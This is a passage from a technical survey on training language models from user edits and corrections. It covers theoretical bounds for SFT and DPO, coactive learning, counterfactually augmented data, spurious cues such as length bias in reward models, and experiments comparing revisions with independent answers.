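Misra and colleagues use this theory to bound how much worse a trained model can be than the best one, counting both the editing it causes and the drift penalty. The bounds below omit constant factors and use $n$ for the number of edits in the dataset, $\varepsilon$ for a target error, $|\Pi|$ for the number of candidate models, and $\delta$ for the allowed chance that the guarantee fails.

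For SFT, about $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ edits are enough to bring the error down to

$$\varepsilon+\min\big(\eta_{\max}D,\;\bar\eta_{\max}\sqrt{D}\big),\qquad \eta_{\max}=1-\min_x\gamma_{\min}(x)$$

$D$ is the average gap between the model that wrote the drafts and the best model, and $\bar\eta_{\max}$ is a version of $\eta_{\max}$ averaged over prompts. More data shrinks $\varepsilon$ but not the second term, which is large when edits fix only part of the problem. In the example with two answers, $\eta_{\max}D$ is 0.6.

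DPO's bound has no such leftover term. It can reach any error $\varepsilon$ if

$$n\;\gtrsim\;\frac{C_{\text{PREF}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta^2\,\sigma'(-V_{\max})^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

$C_{\text{PREF}}$ measures coverage. It is small if a model that is accurate about the collected pairs must also be accurate about the answers it would write itself. $V_{\max}$ limits how large the model's implied rewards can get, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. Because the sigmoid flattens quickly, raising $V_{\max}$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the required number of edits by about 870.

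Learning from edit cost requires

$$n\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)+\bar C_\star^2\,d(\mathcal{F})\,\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the set of cost functions the developers consider, and $d(\mathcal{F})$ measures its complexity. This method works best when a simple function can predict how much users will edit. The reference model must write good answers reasonably often, which $\bar C_\star^2$ measures, but the method doesn't need the balance equation. In the example with two answers, $\bar C_\star^2$ is about 8. If the reference model gave the correct answer only once in 1,000 attempts, $\bar C_\star^2$ would rise to about 810.

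The bounds assume that training finds the model that best fits the data, so they don't cover the ways DPO can go wrong during training. They also define the best model as the one whose answers users edit least, so the one-week advice would count as flawless if every surgeon left it unedited.

### Training on full and partial edits

Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO with simulated users. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct drafted 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails for each type of user, and Qwen3-32B edited them. Each kind of source document had several hidden preferences, such as "second person narrative" and "show emotions". Some users edited to satisfy all of these preferences, while others applied a random subset of them each time.

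The test used 200 new requests per task, always with users who applied every preference. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the model's answer, so lower is better. A score above 1 means users made more edits than the answer had words.

| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
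| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during the test | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, SFT on full edits reduced the editing by 43%, while SFT on partial edits hardly reduced it, as the bound for SFT predicts. On emails, SFT scored only 0.04 worse with partial edits than with full ones. This gap is close to the noise, since the untrained model's score also differs by 0.02 between the two email columns.

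DPO did better than SFT on partial edits in both tasks, but its lead on summaries is doubtful. SFT's summary score varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.19), and the two methods scored almost the same when Llama-3.3-70B played the user in the test, with 0.77 for SFT and 0.78 for DPO. On emails, DPO kept its lead with the new user, scoring 0.30 against SFT's 0.39.

The theory doesn't explain why DPO on full edits of summaries was worse than no training. The DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues tried several training settings, but the repetition continued, so they cut off each answer once it began to loop. Lai and colleagues also saw more repetition after plain DPO, and likelihood displacement may be the cause here too. Adding an SFT loss, a known remedy for displacement, lowered the score on full edits of summaries to 0.21,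 but on partial edits of emails the combined loss was no better than no training. Misra and colleagues suspect they gave the SFT loss the wrong weight.

Their other way of combining methods keeps the trained models separate and picks one for each request. It favours models whose answers have needed little editing so far, but also tries those it has rarely used. They intended this to avoid bad results in any one setting. Its average worst-case gap to the best method was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the combined loss, so the test doesn't show which is better. They didn't test learning from edit cost, because the version in their proof is too hard to compute.

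Experiments with simulated users may understate the harm of partial edits. Each simulated user skipped preferences at random, so every preference still shaped thousands of edits in the dataset. Real users may all skip the same fault, as physicians did with some of the planted errors, leaving no pair in the data that corrects it. The simulated preferences also concerned style and format, where a reader can see what is missing without looking anything up.

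### Coactive learning

The idea of learning from imperfect corrections comes from earlier work on search engines and recommendations. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied a system that shows a result $y_t$ for each request $x_t$, after which the user returns a slightly better result $\bar y_t$. They measure the quality of a correction by how much of the shortfall it makes up:

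$$U(x_t,\bar y_t)-U(x_t,y_t)\;\ge\;\alpha\,\big(U(x_t,y_t^*)-U(x_t,y_t)\big)-\xi_t$$

$U$ is how useful a result is to the user, $y_t^*$ is the best possible result, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the shortfall that a correction recovers. The term $\xi_t$ allows for rounds in which the user's correction recovers less than that fraction.

A user who always fixes one of four equally serious faults recovers a quarter of the shortfall, so $\alpha$ is 0.25 in coactive learning. The same user has a $\gamma_{\min}$ of zero in Misra and colleagues' theory, so coactive learning describes steady, small improvements better.

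Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, scores a result by a weighted sum of its features and shows the one with the highest score. After each correction, it adds the features of the corrected result to the weights and subtracts those of the result it showed. Features that both results share cancel. The average shortfall over $T$ rounds, called regret, is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t+\frac{2R\,\|w_*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

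Here $w_*$ is the user's true weights and $R$ is a limit on the size of the features. Each update moves the weights towards $w_*$ by the amount of usefulness the correction added. But the weights can't grow faster than $2R\sqrt{T}$, because the system always shows what it currently rates highest, so no correction scores higher under the current weights. This limits the total usefulness the corrections can add. Since each correction recovers at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the shortfall, the total shortfall is limited too.

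If $R\|w_*\|$ is 1 and there are no bad rounds, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.02 for perfect corrections and 0.2 for corrections that recover a tenth of the shortfall. The weaker corrections would need 100 times as many rounds to reach a bound of 0.02. In a test on search rankings, the actual difference was much smaller than tenfold because simulated users often improved a ranking by more than the minimum.

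When a user leaves a faulty result unchanged, $\xi_t$ equals $\alpha$ times the shortfall. The bound divides $\xi_t$ by $\alpha$, which restores the whole shortfall, so coactive learning doesn't solve the problem of tolerated errors. It also relies on users correcting the system's latest results so that later corrections can fix what earlier ones missed, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset of old edits.

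Shivaswamy and Joachims checked whether real behaviour provides such improvements, using data from 16 students who had searched Google for answers to ten questions. Moving a student's clicked results to the top improved the ranking for about 60% of queries and worsened it for about 10%. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) later extended the theory to experts who can make only small, local improvements, and *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) extended it to robots.

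### Turning edits into written preferences

The tasks in Misra and colleagues' experiment come from Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. Their framework, PRELUDE, doesn't train the language model at all. It describes in words what the user seems to want and adds the description to later prompts. Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

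1. It finds the past requests most similar to the new one and combines the preferences stored with them.
2. The model writes an answer with those preferences in its prompt, and the user edits it.
3. If the user changed a lot, the model describes a preference that would explain the edits, and CIPHER stores it.
4. If the user changed little or nothing, CIPHER stores the preferences it had just used.

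The last step treats unchanged text as approved. Gao and colleagues included it because a model prompted to explain an edit that changes almost nothing would infer that the user has no preferences. If a user leaves faults in the text because they tolerate them, this step would store the wrong preference.

Partial descriptions of a user's preferences can improve over time. For summaries of Reddit posts, the simulated user wanted a brief, emotional narrative in the second person. One preference CIPHER stored in round 14 mentioned only concise and coherent storytelling, but by round 102 CIPHER had added the second person.

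Over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Learning a single description of the user's preferences for all kinds of document made summaries worse than learning nothing, because the preferences differed between documents. GPT-4 both wrote the answers and played the user. When asked directly to edit an answer as the user, it always changed something, even if the answer already met every preference, so Gao and colleagues had it first decide whether an edit was needed.

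A small test with people gave similar results. In 11 of 15 comparisons, most of the seven judges preferred CIPHER's summary to the one from the best alternative method. Three people who edited CIPHER's summaries to fit a given preference left 60% of them unchanged on average, compared with 76.7% when the model had been told the preference.

### Corrections to robots

Robotics researchers face the same question when a person stops a robot and redirects it. The new path may be only an acceptable recovery from a bad position. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) therefore treat it as better than the robot's planned path, without assuming it is the best. They used 876 corrections by 120 people who had supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects.

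Researchers compared the corrected and planned paths in two ways and tested how well each comparison revealed where the person wanted the object to go. Comparing the paths moment by moment gave an average error (KL divergence) of 0.07, while comparing one average score per path gave 0.70. The case for comparing moment by moment resembles the case for token-level rewards.

Wang and Fitzgerald also used what happened before the correction. One version of their method assumed that the person saw the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse until they stepped in. It predicted the time of the next correction to within 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.18 seconds for the version that learned from the corrected path moment by moment. People may therefore put up with behaviour they dislike for a while before they correct it. A draft and its edited version don't record this timing. Wang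 and Fitzgerald didn't control a robot with what the method learned, so it is unknown whether doing so would reduce the need for corrections.

Even a complete correction can leave the reason for it unclear. When a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, they also move it away from the table's edge and lengthen its path. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move the objects until the motion is acceptable. In one test, a cup that the robot could ignore stood next to a laptop that it had to avoid. None of the four models they trained on corrections to the robot's path learned that the laptop was the reason. With corrections that moved the laptop, one model learned this well, and two others learned to avoid too wide an area. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so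 it is still unclear whether ordinary users would choose to correct the scene.

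## Intended distinctions and superficial cues

A corrected answer can leave the reason for the correction unclear. If a reviser replaces "iron" with "aluminium" and also adds a sentence, a model could learn to name the right metal, to write longer answers, or both. The extra sentence is a superficial cue, a feature that separates corrected text from uncorrected text but isn't the reason the correction is better. Researchers first studied this problem in classifiers, which read a text and assign it a label.

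### Edits that flip a label

A classifier that learns to tell positive film reviews from negative ones may treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review, because the word appears more often in those. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried to break such associations by pairing each text with a minimally edited copy that has a different label. They paid crowdworkers 65 cents per revision to reverse each review's sentiment without unnecessary changes. In one revision, the "worst ever" scene in a sports film became the "wildest ever", and the rating rose from 3 stars to 8. A horror film's review still contains "horror" after such an edit, so the word appears in both the positive and negative versions and no longer predicts the label.

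They tested several classifiers, including an SVM, which adds up a weight for each word, and BERT, an early language model already trained on a large amount of text. The table shows the percentage of test reviews that each labelled correctly.

| Training reviews | SVM, original tests | SVM, edited tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
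| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both together | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

After training on original reviews alone, the SVM did little better than guessing on edited ones. Replacing half of its 3,400 original training reviews with edited copies lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points on original test reviews and raised it by 33 points on edited ones. Training on the mixed data also helped BERT on other kinds of text. Its accuracy on Amazon product reviews was 85.1% with the mixed data and 80.0% with the same number of original reviews.

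The edited reviews had their own regularities. They were easier to classify than the originals (91.2% against 80.0% for the SVM), probably because the crowdworkers reused a small set of words. "Great", "good" and "best" were among the words they added most often to negative reviews.

### Weaker results on new kinds of text

Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) trained RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, on the resulting 8,300 examples, about 1,700 of them original and the rest edited. On MNLI, a test drawn from a wider range of writing, this model did no better than one trained on 8,300 unedited examples. It beat a model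 trained on only the 1,700 originals, so adding the edits helped, but no more than adding the same number of new examples.

The edited data was less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences against 60,200 in the ordinary data. It also made the model worse on one kind of test, in which the researchers added the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence. The phrase contains a negation but doesn't change the sentence's meaning. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits had strengthened an existing link between negation words and contradiction, since inserting "not" is an easy way to turn agreement into contradiction.

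Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, explain statistically how such links arise. They assume that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should predict the label, since even "amazing" can be sarcastic. Suppose the people collecting the data discard a fraction $r$ of the negative examples that contain a given word. The share of the remaining examples with that word that are positive is then

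$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If $r$ is 0.5, "amazing" appears in a positive review 67% of the time. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share, but it makes the imbalance easier to detect. With $n$ examples containing the word, a share counts as statistically different from one half if it exceeds

$$\frac12+\frac{z}{2\sqrt n}$$

where $z$ sets how strict the test is. With $z$ at 3, the threshold is 65% for 100 examples and 51.5% for 10,000.

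Gardner and colleagues conclude that, under strong independence assumptions, the only practical way to get unbiased edits from biased originals is for half of the edits to change the label. Suppose 67% of the original reviews containing "amazing" are positive and the editors leave that word alone. If every edit flips the label, 67% of the edited reviews containing the word are negative. If half of the edits flip the label, half of those reviews are positive. Combining originals with flipped copies, as Kaushik and colleagues did, also balances the words that editors leave alone, but not the words they insert.

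Data edited by experts fits this argument. In the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, for the median word, 43% of edits changed the answer, and almost all words in the edited questions stopped predicting the answer. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many predictive words as the originals.

### Why edits to answers are different

Kaushik and colleagues had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews edited to reverse their sentiment, so half of the edited reviews were positive. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, but whether a review had been edited didn't predict its sentiment. When revisers correct a model's answers, however, the edited text is always the better one, so any sign of editing predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with the fault being corrected.

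The training task also differs, since a classifier has to label a given text, whereas a language model has to write a good answer from the prompt alone. Classifier results are therefore a better guide to which cues a model might pick up from edits than to how much its writing would improve.

### Features that editors never touch

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a small linear model to show how edits can also hide useful features. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and each example has robust features $x_r$, whose relation to the label is stable, and spurious features $x_s$, whose relation to it can change:

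$$x_r\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_r,\,I),\qquad x_s\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_s,\,I)$$

Both kinds of feature are normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label. If $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1, a linear model fitted by least squares has weights of $\mu_r/3$ on the robust features and $\mu_s/3$ on the spurious ones, because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

A complete edit flips the label and moves all the robust features to the average for the opposite label, leaving the spurious features unchanged. Each spurious feature then appears equally often with both labels. The fitted weights become the correct ones, $\mu_r/2$ for the robust features and zero for the spurious features.

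Now suppose editors change only some of the robust features. The others also appear equally often with both labels, so their weights fall to zero along with the spurious ones. Let $a=\|\mu_{r1}\|^2$ be the share of the robust signal that lies in the features editors do change. On test data where the spurious features no longer predict the label, the average squared gap between the fitted model's predictions and the right model's is

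$$\frac16\ \text{ without edits},\qquad \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}\ \text{ with incomplete edits}$$

If editors change features that carry a quarter of the signal, the error is 0.30 with the edits and 0.17 without them. Incomplete edits help only if $a$ is above one half. The paper gives this break-even point as about 0.77, which doesn't follow from its stated assumptions, but by either figure narrow edits can be worse than none.

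Joshi and He then sorted real edits by type. For each type, they trained RoBERTa on 700 natural language inference examples and 700 edited copies, and tested it on several types of edit. The baseline was trained on a similar number of unedited examples. The figures show accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Tested on word swaps | Insertions | Changed quantities | Negations |
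|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions made the model better at insertions and worse at every other category in the table. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because they include many kinds of change. The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, where training on word swaps raised accuracy on all five types of edit tested. But only 683 of the 9,427 examples there were edits, so the model still had plenty of unedited text to learn from.

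Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He added types of edit one at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Adding more edits from the same source helped less. Training on edited data gave higher accuracy than training on ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. With the full edited dataset, RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI, compared with 73.8% after training on ordinary examples.

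The same gap can arise in a milder form with corrected answers. If neither answer in a pair includes a warning, the comparison doesn't depend on warnings, so training leaves their weight roughly unchanged instead of pushing it to zero. A model that already gives warnings may therefore keep giving them.

### More varied, less minimal edits

In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) responded to these results with larger, more natural edits. Their method picks out the concepts in a sentence from a film review, such as "movie" and "plot devices". A GPT-2 model trained on text with the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence that contains them. A loose version starts from only the first word of the original sentence, while a tighter version keeps that sentence's longest neutral opening.

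They compared these sentences with minimal edits made by two automatic methods and by Kaushik and colleagues' crowdworkers. Every row of the table uses the same total amount of training data, and the last three columns give accuracy on text from other domains.

| Source of the edits | Edit distance | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Automatic removal or replacement of key words | 8 | 77.0 | 93.2 | 90.0 |
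| Automatic replacement with antonyms | 13 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| Generated, tighter | 48 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Generated, loose | 89 | 78.9 | 94.9 | 91.8 |
| Human minimal edits | 20 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

The generated sentences beat the automatic minimal edits by 0.5 to 1.9 points. But human minimal edits did about as well as the generated sentences on Amazon and Yelp and better on Twitter, so the automatic edits may have failed because they were poor rather than because they were small. One of them changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately" in a sentence that was already positive, so the sentiment stayed the same. The generated sentences had problems too, since only about half of the tighter ones changed the sentiment in a check of 50 examples from each source.

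Howard and colleagues also found that generated sentences more similar to the originals gave better results than less similar ones on five of eight tests. Removing the requirement to keep the original concepts made results worse on nearly all the tests. They conclude that the best degree of similarity lies between a minimal edit and an unrelated example. Their results are stronger evidence for varied edits than for large ones.

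### A rule that is right 90% of the time

Revisers leave marks on the text they correct, such as a typical length, favourite phrases or a more formal tone. In the three-part split of a difference between answers, these marks are shallow bias. Suppose revisers fix factual errors in 100 answers, making 90 of them longer and 10 shorter. A rule that always picks the longer answer would choose the corrected one in 90% of these pairs without using the facts. It would score about the same on new pairs from the same revisers, so high accuracy on such pairs doesn't show that a model has learned to recognise errors. Some of the 85.2% accuracy of Xu and colleagues' reward model may come from such cues.

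A model can learn the fact rule and the length rule together. Consider a reward model with only two weights, $f$ for factual accuracy and $\ell$ for length, where the answers in each pair differ by one unit in each feature. Its average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$0.9\log\big(1+e^{-(f+\ell)}\big)+0.1\log\big(1+e^{-(f-\ell)}\big)$$

Both weights start at zero, and the first training step raises $f$ by 0.5 units and $\ell$ by 0.4. $f$ then keeps growing because the more accurate answer is preferred in every pair, while $\ell$ settles at $\tfrac12\ln 9$, or about 1.1. The trained model ranks all 100 pairs correctly. But when two answers are equally accurate and one is a unit longer, it gives the longer one a 75% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning with this reward model would therefore encourage long answers.

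This example assumes that factual accuracy is as easy to detect as length. Detecting length requires no knowledge of the subject, so length could have a larger share of the influence in practice.

### Rewriting both answers in one style

*Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents *HA-DPO*, a method for models that describe images. GPT-4 first compares a model's description with human notes on the image and corrects the sentences that seem wrong. The corrected description becomes the better answer and the original the worse one, but the better answer is now partly in GPT-4's style. To remove this difference in style, GPT-4 writes three new versions of each answer, with instructions not to change any information.

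Without this step, training could make the model repeat itself. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of four-word sequences in a description that were distinct; a lower share means more repetition. With DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1, the share was 90.0% after training on rewritten pairs and 25.9% after training on pairs with mismatched styles. With $\beta$ at 1, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, the shares were 95.4% and 91.8%.

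These figures show that matching the styles made training more stable, but we can't tell whether it also taught the model more about accuracy, because the paper doesn't report hallucination rates for the mismatched pairs. With matched styles, the share of sentences containing a hallucination fell only modestly, from 47.3% to 44.4% for MiniGPT-4 and from 36.7% to 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

Giving both descriptions the same style doesn't remove every cue either. In the paper's example of a skiing photograph, the first rewrite of the faulty description has 83 words and the first rewrite of the corrected one has 38. The correction had dropped sentences about trees and the sky because the notes on the image didn't mention them. If this happened often, a model could lower its loss by writing less.

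### Control edits and several revisers

Gardner and colleagues' result about flipping half of the labels suggests another remedy, in which revisers also make some edits that don't improve the answer. A reviser could reword a correct answer, lengthen it or make it more formal without changing its meaning. The two versions would form a tie, like those that Moya and colleagues add to preference data. In the example with 100 pairs, ties between long and short answers would push $\ell$ towards zero, because the loss on the ties falls only if the model stops rewarding length, whereas the loss on the factual corrections shrinks as $f$ grows. Neutral edits are hard to make, though, since a longer answer may also be clearer.

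Revisers could also damage good answers on purpose. The edited version would be the worse one in those pairs, so marks that appear in every edit would no longer predict which answer is better.

Using several revisers helps if their habits differ. Gardner and colleagues argue that unrelated biases tend to average out across many annotators, but that biases from shared instructions or common word choices remain. Habits also have to oppose each other to average out. If one reviser in ten always ends with the same polite phrase and nobody removes such phrases, it appears in fewer pairs than if that reviser had written every revision, but it still marks the better answer whenever it appears.

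### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, cancel a rewriter's marks by using the rewriter twice. They wanted to measure how much a reward model responds to one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment or length. A simple approach is to have GPT-4o change that attribute and compare the scores before and after. But GPT-4o also makes other changes, such as correcting typos. RATE therefore asks it to change the attribute back, and compares the first rewrite with the second. For a text $y$ that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

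$$R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $\text{Re}(y,0)$ is a rewrite without the attribute and $\text{Re}(\cdot,1)$ puts it back.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE by estimating how starting with a vowel affects a film review's score, when the true effect was known to be zero. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. RATE instead compares the first rewrite with a second, in which GPT-4o restored the opening vowel. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. Across the dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the share of misspelled words increased, while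 the estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong.

The method assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score does not depend on the attribute. The first assumption fails if a rewriter adds detail when making an answer more helpful and removes it when making the answer less helpful.

When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to existing reward models, the estimated effect of length on reward was much smaller than in a plain comparison of long and short answers. Some reports of length bias may therefore partly reflect other differences between the texts.

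They didn't use it to make training data, but the same idea could apply. Suppose a reviser turns the draft about the crust into "By mass, the three most common elements in the Earth's crust are oxygen, silicon and aluminium." The reviser could then put iron back in place of aluminium. A preference pair of these two versions would differ only in the metal, even though the reviser had reworded most of the draft.

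### Training reward models on controlled pairs

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine improved answers, damaged answers and ties in a method called Crome. It works as follows:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It improves a weaker answer on one attribute or damages a stronger one, changing as little else as possible.
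3. The researchers pair answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie, because neither answer is any use.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss applies to the pairs with a better answer. For a tie with a score difference of $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

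which is lowest when the two scores are equal. If the question is about French cooking, for example, both answers about the Earth's crust should get the same score, however long or polished they are.

The next table gives the percentage of pairs that models based on Gemma-2-9B ranked correctly on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. RRM is an earlier method that also adds training pairs to reduce reliance on superficial cues. The models in the table read both answers together. With models that score each answer separately, Crome beat RRM by 2.0 points on average but did 3.3 points worse on difficult chat.

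| Training | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

reWordBench tests reliance on superficial cues more directly by altering texts without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome ranked answers more accurately than the other methods on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench in relative terms, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. Much of Crome's lead over RRM on altered texts therefore comes from its higher accuracy on the original texts, and changes that preserve meaning still reduce its accuracy considerably.

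Srivastava and colleagues also checked whether the gains depended on Gemini. With the open model Gemma-3-27B making the edits, Crome scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench, compared with 82.5% and 64.7% for RRM. In another test, reward models chose the best of 32 answers to each prompt. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary reward model's choice in 21.9%, and the rest were ties.

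Every version of Crome that included ties did better than one trained only on improved and damaged answers. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping much of its own style. This may be because a model can learn to score two irrelevant answers equally and still prefer the longer of two relevant ones.

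Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, the error from training on such edits grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that changing a real attribute doesn't change any spurious ones. Many corrections break this assumption, since adding a missing fact usually makes an answer longer.

### The same problem in gold rewrites

A gold rewrite differs from the draft in many more ways than a minimal edit does, so there are more cues a model could learn. But if many people write the rewrites independently, most of those differences are inconsistent from one rewrite to the next. For example, one writer might put the conclusion first while another puts it last.

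Irregular differences can still mislead a model when there is little data. Suppose 1,000 incidental features each have an even chance of favouring the better or the worse answer in a pair. In 100 pairs, about two of these features would favour the better answer at least 65 times by luck. In 10,000 pairs, an equally lucky feature would favour the better answer only about 51.5% of the time.

The differences become consistent when all the gold rewrites come from one source. For example, Huang and Goyal's model learned to use emojis and bold text from Gemma's answers.

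A gold rewrite can change things that a minimal editor would leave unchanged, such as the order of an explanation or what it omits. It is therefore less likely to cause the gap Joshi and He describe, but the model has to find these useful differences among many others.

### Separating the two kinds of learning

Researchers can find out what a model has learned by varying the correction and the reviser's mark separately. For the crust answer, with length as the mark, this takes four versions:

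| Version | Text | Correct | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon and iron. | No | No |
| B | The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon and aluminium. | Yes | No |
| C | The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon and iron, which make up most of the crust. | No | Yes |
| D | The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon and aluminium, which make up most of the crust. | Yes | Yes |

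If $s$ is a reward model's score for each version, the effects of the correction and of the extra length are

$$\tfrac12\big[(s_B-s_A)+(s_D-s_C)\big]\quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\big[(s_C-s_A)+(s_D-s_B)\big]$$

Comparing B with C is the most revealing because a model that follows the facts always picks B, while a model that follows length always picks C. On ordinary pairs from the example with 100 edits, the first model would score 100% and the second 90%. On pairs like B and C, the first would still score 100%, but the second would score 0%. For a model trained with DPO, researchers can replace $s$ with $g$, the change in each version's log-probability since training began. They should also count the errors in the model's own answers to new questions and check whether those answers have become longer.

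People who did not work on the training data should write the test versions, since the original revisers might leave other marks that nobody thought to vary. The test should also include kinds of fault that the revisers did not correct in the training data. If a model reliably picks B for familiar faults but does no better than chance on new ones, it has learned the intended distinction only for the faults it was trained on.

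## Experiments that compare edits with rewrites

In a clean test, one reviser would write both a minimal edit and an equally good gold rewrite for every draft, and separate copies of the same model would be trained on the edits and on the rewrites. Experiments in chat, code and mathematics have come close, but they all varied something besides the format.

### One writer, with and without the draft

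In the closest comparison, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used 32,000 prompts to build several sets of preference pairs for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three of them matter here:

- Revisions: Llama drafted an answer and GPT-4-turbo revised it. The revision counted as better than the draft. They call this method Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR).
- Independent answers: GPT-4-turbo answered the prompt without seeing Llama's draft, and its answer counted as better than the draft.
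- Ranked samples: Llama wrote two answers, and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one.

The first two sets have the same prompts, the same rejected drafts and the same writer of the better answers. They differ mainly in whether that writer worked from the draft.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on each set with five methods. One of these, KTO-pair, compares the change in each answer's probability with how far the whole model has drifted. Each run made 18 passes through the data, and after every pass they tested the model on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. The original model scored 41.45% on its June 2024 version. The table shows each run's largest gain in percentage points.

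| Training method | Revisions | Independent answers | Ranked samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.65 | 2.45 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.55 | −5.00 | 4.00 |
| KTO-pair | 2.15 | −1.20 | 2.45 |
| APO-zero | 7.65 | −1.70 | 4.65 |
| APO-down | −1.05 | −6.50 | 3.65 |

Revisions gave the largest gain, 7.65 points, while independent answers gained at most 2.45. But revisions beat ranked samples only with APO-zero, which makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. With DPO, revisions gained 0.55 points and ranked samples gained 4.00.

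These figures are noisy, since the June version has 988 questions and a score near 50% therefore has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Taking the best of 18 scores on the test itself also inflates every gain. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the same models on the August version, the best gains were 5.95 points for revisions, 5.35 for ranked samples and 5.05 for independent answers. Revisions' lead over independent answers thus shrank from 5.2 points to 0.9. The gap under DPO disappeared, with revisions gaining 5.05 points and ranked samples 5.20.

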